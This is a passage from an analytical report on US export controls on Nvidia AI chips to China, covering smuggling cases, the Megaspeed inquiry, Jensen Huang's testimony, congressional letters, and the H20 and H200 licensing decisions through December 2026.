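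The alleged fraud was against the suppliers of the servers. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that investigators found Dell and Supermicro had sent servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, to companies in Singapore, which then exported them to Malaysia. If the servers did contain Nvidia chips, Nvidia's own sale was to an American server maker, the kind of sale that makes the 99% figure seem reassuring.

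In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies in the case, and the authorities had by then seized S$56 million in assets. In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, a company director, over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The other four defendants face fraud charges, and three of them also face money-laundering charges (Tan, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, 2026). The route that investigators have publicly described ends in Malaysia. It may well have continued to China, but the case is not yet evidence about DeepSeek.

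### Nvidia's records on DeepSeek

Nvidia gave the House Select Committee on China some documents, which Moolenaar described in a letter to Lutnick dated 28 January 2026 and published by the committee. He wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and that Nvidia had proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for businesses. Moolenaar concluded that Nvidia had undermined the export controls by helping DeepSeek get nearly the best performance in the world out of the H800, a chip meant to be too weak for that.

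He supported this with a line from Nvidia's internal reporting: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training." (A GPU hour is one chip running for an hour.) The same sentence appears in the summary of the technical paper that DeepSeek published with V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek also wrote in the paper that it used 2,048 H800s, which works out to about 57 days of training. At the paper's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the training cost about $5.6 million, the figure that made headlines in January 2025. Nvidia's staff were repeating a public number, which doesn't show how much of the efficiency came from their help.

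The main news in the documents was that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek. This is less damning than Moolenaar made it sound, because he acknowledged that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time and that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. He quoted Nvidia as saying it worked with DeepSeek "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". Chip companies usually help skilled customers for this reason, and it matches Nvidia's general case for selling to China.

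As evidence of military use, Moolenaar cited research that found Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation planners using DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download these models, so the military could have used them without the cooperation of DeepSeek or Nvidia. It is harder to dismiss his broader point that Nvidia could not have known in advance where its help would end up and could not promise much about future customers.

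He did not report finding any H100s in the records, and if the documents had shown that DeepSeek was using banned chips, he would surely have said so in the letter. The H800s are not evidence of a violation, because DeepSeek could have bought them lawfully. CSIS's *DeepSeek* notes that Chinese buyers acquired an enormous number of A800s and H800s in the year or so when this was legal, and that Nvidia's total disclosed sales to China in roughly that period exceeded $9 billion. CSIS also explains that DeepSeek's own account isn't decisive, because if the company had trained on H100s, it would have had a reason to hide this illegal activity.

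In his July 2025 letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar wrote that H20s had "directly enabled the development" of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and cited the April report. That report lists 30,000 H20s in the SemiAnalysis estimate and recommends restricting the chip, but it contains no such finding. In September 2025, DeepSeek wrote in *Nature* that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s. The H20 was legal when DeepSeek built R1, so the company had nothing to gain by leaving it out. DeepSeek may have used H20s to run R1 for the public, or for experiments it didn't describe, but no published evidence supports the claim that they directly enabled the model's development.

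### The Shanghai site and Huang's trip

Warren and Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Huang twice in 2025 about Nvidia's activities in China. On 28 May they asked about a research centre Nvidia was reportedly planning in Shanghai, which they considered a risk to national and economic security. Nvidia replied that it was leasing more space for its existing employees there and that their work would stay the same. Its public answer did not include a list of staff and projects, which could have confirmed this.

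On 11 July, just before Huang travelled to China, they asked him not to meet companies that worked with the Chinese military or were suspected of undermining the chip controls. Nvidia did not address the request in its reply, which said that America wins when its technology sets the global standard. Two days later CNN reported Huang's remark that "we don't have to worry" about the Chinese military using American chips. Moolenaar quoted the remark to Lutnick the following January.

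### The Supermicro indictment

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Tom's Hardware, he also reportedly told lawmakers that Nvidia's customers know diversion is forbidden and "monitor themselves very carefully".

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. IANS (2026) puts the scale of the alleged scheme at more than $510 million, while The Daily Perspective's *US Senators Demand Suspension of Nvidia Export Licences as Smuggling Case Unfolds* (2026) puts it at $2.5 billion. The larger figure appears to cover all the servers sold through the alleged scheme, and the smaller one only those that prosecutors specifically allege went to China. If so, $510 million is the safer figure for diversion, and is more than twice the $240 million not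 covered by Nvidia's 99% figure.

Banks and Warren responded in a letter to Commerce, which the Senate Banking Committee published. They cited Huang's denial and a reported 3,400% surge in shipments of Nvidia-type processors to Malaysia, and suggested that he had misled lawmakers. The indictment shows that Huang was wrong to rely on customers to monitor themselves, but not that he knew this in May 2025. The case against Supermicro's people is still an allegation.

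### Megaspeed and the Commerce inquiry

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company spun off from a Chinese one, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, which raises a harder question about what Nvidia knew. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Lutnick about the company on 13 October 2025, after The New York Times investigated it. In the letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025), he put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year. He also described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes.

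Cherney reports that Megaspeed allegedly sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China over the internet. This differs from smuggling because it would give Chinese developers computing power without moving any hardware to China. Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating the company for suspected breaches of local law. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

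Cotton asked Commerce to open an investigation, apparently unaware that it already had. The Department of Justice (2026) published this timeline in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November 2026:

- In 2024 Commerce began investigating Megaspeed for possible export-control violations.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers.
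- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a less straightforward account that the New York Times had published eight days earlier. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents on the case, saying that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given him permission. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who reportedly told them to keep strictly following the rules. Some officials thought the contact might have tainted the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

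The joint statement was meant to correct "inaccurate information", but it neither mentioned nor denied the emails. Even so, "halted" is misleading, because Commerce stopped while the Justice Department carried on. The reported facts also don't show that Nvidia asked for a halt. They do show that its lawyer contacted investigators about one of its customers, relying on a senior official's permission, which was at best unwise. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) reports that there were still no public charges by 1 December 2026.

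The case became a national story in November 2026, partly because US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had given her no confidential information.

### Huang's testimony on smuggling

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) said this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling, which he had long denied. Huang said it happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers.

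Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he worded this carefully, saying he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. His position on Megaspeed changed within days. In the statement he prepared for a House interview on 1 December, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later he told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was diverting them.

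Huang's wording matters because liability can depend on knowledge, which under US export rules includes awareness of a high probability. NPR reports Huang's testimony that he learned in 2024 of the government's investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia blocked the company in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for its sales records. Nvidia calls the block voluntary and points out that BIS never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia a formal letter requiring a licence. That is a reasonable defence of selling in 2024, but it weakens with each warning sign. Huang's statement in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion looks careless, given that he knew the government was investigating a major customer for it.

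A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The criminal investigation of Megaspeed was still open, so this was not a final clearance. But the statement came from the department running that investigation, and no published evidence contradicts it.

At the hearing, Huang also gave the frankest answer yet to the April 2025 request for a list of end users. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that their users were "not my customers" and that knowing the end users was "a real problem for the world, for us". Nvidia had already deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are, but Huang said that some customers and countries might not accept it. According to the House Foreign Affairs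 Committee's Republican majority, he also didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a direct customer, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it had stopped selling to the company.

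## What the dates of decisions show about the letters' effect on policy

The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 after several lawmakers had asked it to, and this is their best claim to influence. The ban came before the House Select Committee on China released its report on DeepSeek, but the committee took some of the credit that July, stating in a press release that the ban "closely followed" the report.

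### The H20 decision in April 2025

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 January | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi ask Waltz to consider controls on the H20 |
| 3 February | Warren and Hawley ask Lutnick to restrict it |
| 9 April | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence |
| 14 April | The government tells Nvidia that the requirement is indefinite; Warren's office announces her letter |
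| 15 April | Nvidia discloses the requirement; date on Warren's letter |
| 16 April | The Select Committee publishes its DeepSeek report and writes to Nvidia |

The government told Nvidia about the requirement a week before the committee published its report, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The public learned of it one day before the report came out. The committee might have shown officials its findings in advance, but its press release does not mention doing so.

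Warren, too, urged Lutnick to restrict the H20 after the government had done so in private. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025), she responded to reports that Commerce had paused its plan to restrict the chip after Huang attended a $1-million-a-head dinner with Trump. NPR ran one of these reports on 9 April, the same day the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence.

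The January and February letters arrived early enough to influence the restriction, which came about nine weeks after Warren and Hawley's. But Commerce could only pause a plan it already had, and Warren's office noted that the Biden administration had never finalised limits on the chips, so the idea of restricting them was probably older than the letters. DeepSeek's success in January also gave lawmakers and officials the same reason to act. The restriction could easily have followed the letters even if nobody at Commerce had read them.

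The reasons officials gave are slight evidence against congressional influence. Warren and Hawley had based their argument mainly on AI inference, whereas Nvidia said the government was worried about supercomputers. A Commerce spokesperson cited "the President's directive to safeguard our national and economic security". Officials rarely credit a letter even when it has influenced them, so their failure to mention the letters doesn't prove much. The early letters may well have added some pressure for a decision that Commerce was already considering, but it is hard to claim more than that.

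### The reversal and the revenue deal

The restriction lasted about three months, and lawmakers' letters of protest in July did not persuade the administration to bring it back. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China.

Beijing then ordered a halt to purchases, which did more to stop those sales than Congress had. Someone who looked only at the number of chips shipped might therefore think the July letters had worked.

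Neither Moolenaar nor Commerce appears to have said publicly whether he got the H20 briefing he requested, and a private briefing could easily leave no public record. Warren was clearly unhappy with the response in general. In a December letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she urged him to "stop ignoring the input of bipartisan members of Congress".

### What became of Warren and Hawley's requests

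Warren and Hawley's letter of 3 February is useful for judging influence because it contains four specific requests and names a company for BIS to blacklist. The senators wanted answers by 18 February, but the Senate did not confirm Lutnick until that day.

They first asked him to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule. Instead, the administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, when it announced the rescission. It promised a replacement but had still not issued one by July 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee.

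This left a gap, which The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* traces to the May 2025 announcement. The article quotes McGuire's warning that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. On Sunday 31 May 2026, Commerce issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China, wherever their subsidiaries were. A BIS spokesperson, quoted by Quartz (2026), said the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023". That may be legally correct, but the need for guidance suggests that exporters had not understood the requirements or that BIS had not been enforcing them.

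The second request was to restrict the H20, which they got for those three months.

Their third request, on smuggling, had a mixed result. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged people with trying to smuggle H200s, and in December it announced that it had shut down a large network. But the senators had asked for rules requiring American companies to know their customers, so that they would stop selling to obvious fronts for blacklisted firms. BIS did include a know-your-customer condition in its H200 rule of January 2026, but it applies only to exporters who seek a licence, and not to a server maker that sells to a reseller in Malaysia without vetting it.

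Fourth, they wanted BIS to add ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) to the Entity List and apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Moolenaar had complained in December 2024 that CXMT was not on the list. BIS had still not added it at the end of 2025.

The senators got a better result on a narrower request. They asked Lutnick to add Nettrix, a server maker they described as an alias of the blacklisted Chinese supercomputer company Sugon, to the Entity List. BIS did so on 25 March 2025, seven weeks later. No other request in the letter was matched so closely by a later decision, and a listing is the kind of narrow decision that a letter could plausibly speed up. However, The New York Times had reported on Nettrix in August 2024, in an article the senators cited, so BIS had known about the problem for months.

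The Senate Banking Committee's copy of the letter also has a question about protecting BIS from industry influence. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, indirectly addressed this when he testified to Congress in December 2026. According to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026), Senator Kim said that Teter had described having direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before it issued them, and had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. This is Kim's summary, not a transcript, but if it is accurate, BIS had almost no protection from industry influence.

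### The H200 letters and the January 2026 rule

In November 2025 the press reported that the administration might allow sales of the H200. Warren and Kim wrote to Lutnick on 3 December to oppose them. Five days later, Trump announced that he would approve the sales and that the government would take a 25% cut (Yang, 2025, *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*). The H200 case is a clearer test of influence than the H20 case because the senators wrote before the decision and asked for a definite outcome, which they did not get.

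On 12 December, Warren, Kim and five other Democratic senators sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. They asked how many H200s he would approve, how American buyers would get the first chance at them, what law allowed the 25% fee and how he would keep the chips from the Chinese military. They also asked whether he would license a sale to DeepSeek. They gave him a week to answer. The day before the deadline, Reuters reported that agencies were already reviewing applications.

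Moolenaar wrote on the same day, in a much friendlier tone, to dispute the reported reasoning behind the decision. White House officials had apparently concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its 910C chips in 2026. If Huawei was about to catch up anyway, a ban would cost Nvidia sales and gain the United States little. Moolenaar's letter, published by the House Select Committee on China, replied that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips to match Nvidia's performance. He was right about the chip count, and Epoch AI's later forecast for Huawei suggests that "a few million" was too high.

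He asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. BIS issued its H200 rule on 13 January. Commerce may have briefed him before the rule came out, but the timing does not suggest that it waited for his opinion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, an exporter seeking this review must certify that the United States has enough supply, that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, and that there are safeguards on who the customers are and who can use the chips remotely. The exporter must also make a certification about military end users.

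Several of these conditions correspond to the senators' questions. The letters may have influenced them, but the shortage of chips and the risk of military use were the obvious objections to the sales, and BIS would have had to address both even without the letters.

The testing condition also helps explain how the government collects its 25%. Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan, and applications to export to China from abroad still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a law on imports that threaten national security. Nvidia can then export them under licence.

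Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the ranking members of the two congressional tax committees, called the chip tax "an unconstitutional export tax system" in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the administration can answer that it is taxing an import and that sending the chips to an American laboratory has a security purpose. Even so, it is odd to apply a law against dangerous imports to chips that enter the country only to be re-exported.

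A certification about military users does little good unless someone checks it, and the checks look poor. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released details of Commerce's approval of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. The Pentagon had linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military, according to the Associated Press' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). Wyden and Neal, relying on a New York Times investigation, added that some buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses. The seven senators thus got a rough answer to their first question from a House committee, eleven months late.

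Approved chips are not always delivered. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. It had still made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers meanwhile tried to write some of their requests into law. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House backing, and Congress left it out of the final text in December 2025, as Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *NDAA Lands, Trump Eyes AI Preemption* reports. BIS adopted a much milder version of the idea a month later, when it required H200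 exporters to certify that American supply was sufficient.

Three other bills did better in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced versions of all of them, and in July senators planned to include them in a package of changes to their own defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Each takes up an old complaint from the letters:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, cut from two years in an earlier version. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Democratic senators had complained in July 2025 that nobody consulted them about the H20.
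- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. Kennedy, Rubio, Warren and Hawley had all asked for action on smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had written about equipment in 2024.

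The Chip Security Act may be weaker than it sounds. The version that the House committee passed in March would let Commerce choose "periodic" audits over electronic tracking, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move its chips, or borrow some, before they arrive. Commerce would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but seeing these problems doesn't require much.

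On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one the negotiators needed. The bills were not yet law, and Congress had not yet released the final text, but their prospects were far better than the GAIN AI Act's had been a year earlier.

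### Demands for records and the threat of a subpoena

Warren made her formal ECRA demand on 23 July 2026 over another consequence of dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. Huawei had once used a shell company to order what may have been millions of chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule requiring chip factories to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they have properly checked the customer. That presumption depends on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that once BIS stopped enforcing the requirement, factories could again make chips for unvetted middlemen.

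Her reasoning is convincing. She complained that Kessler had failed to confirm that BIS was enforcing the requirement, and she gave BIS until 7 August to produce its records. It is not publicly clear what she received, and ECRA's confidentiality rules might prevent her from disclosing it.

In November the scandal over Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive changed the politics. Commerce issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the affair. On 11 November, Warren and Senator Chris Coons asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve all their records on Nvidia's exports to China and to confirm in writing by 17 November that they would do so (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). One recipient, Secretary of State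 Marco Rubio, had written to Commerce about chip smuggling two years earlier.

Wyden and Neal sent Lutnick a similar request the next day. A preservation request does not require anyone to hand over documents, but it has more force than an ordinary letter. Wyden and Neal reminded Lutnick that destroying records to obstruct a congressional investigation can lead to prison, and an official who has received that warning would find it hard to plead ignorance. *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026) reports that on 1 December Scott ordered Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro to preserve their documents too.

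By then Scott was also trying to get Lutnick to testify. According to *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (Hanson, 2026), Lutnick had agreed in mid-November to appear on 10 December and then withdrew. Kennedy, who had asked Commerce about smuggling in July 2024, said he would vote for a subpoena. He alleged only "an appearance" that the department was not enforcing its controls and offered no specific evidence that it had knowingly let chips through.

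Scott announced on 1 December that he was prepared to compel Lutnick to testify. Late that evening a White House official said that Lutnick would agree to a new date, and Lutnick committed to 17 December the next day. The committee still authorised Scott on 3 December, by a voice vote with no audible opposition, to issue a subpoena without a further vote if Lutnick fails to appear.
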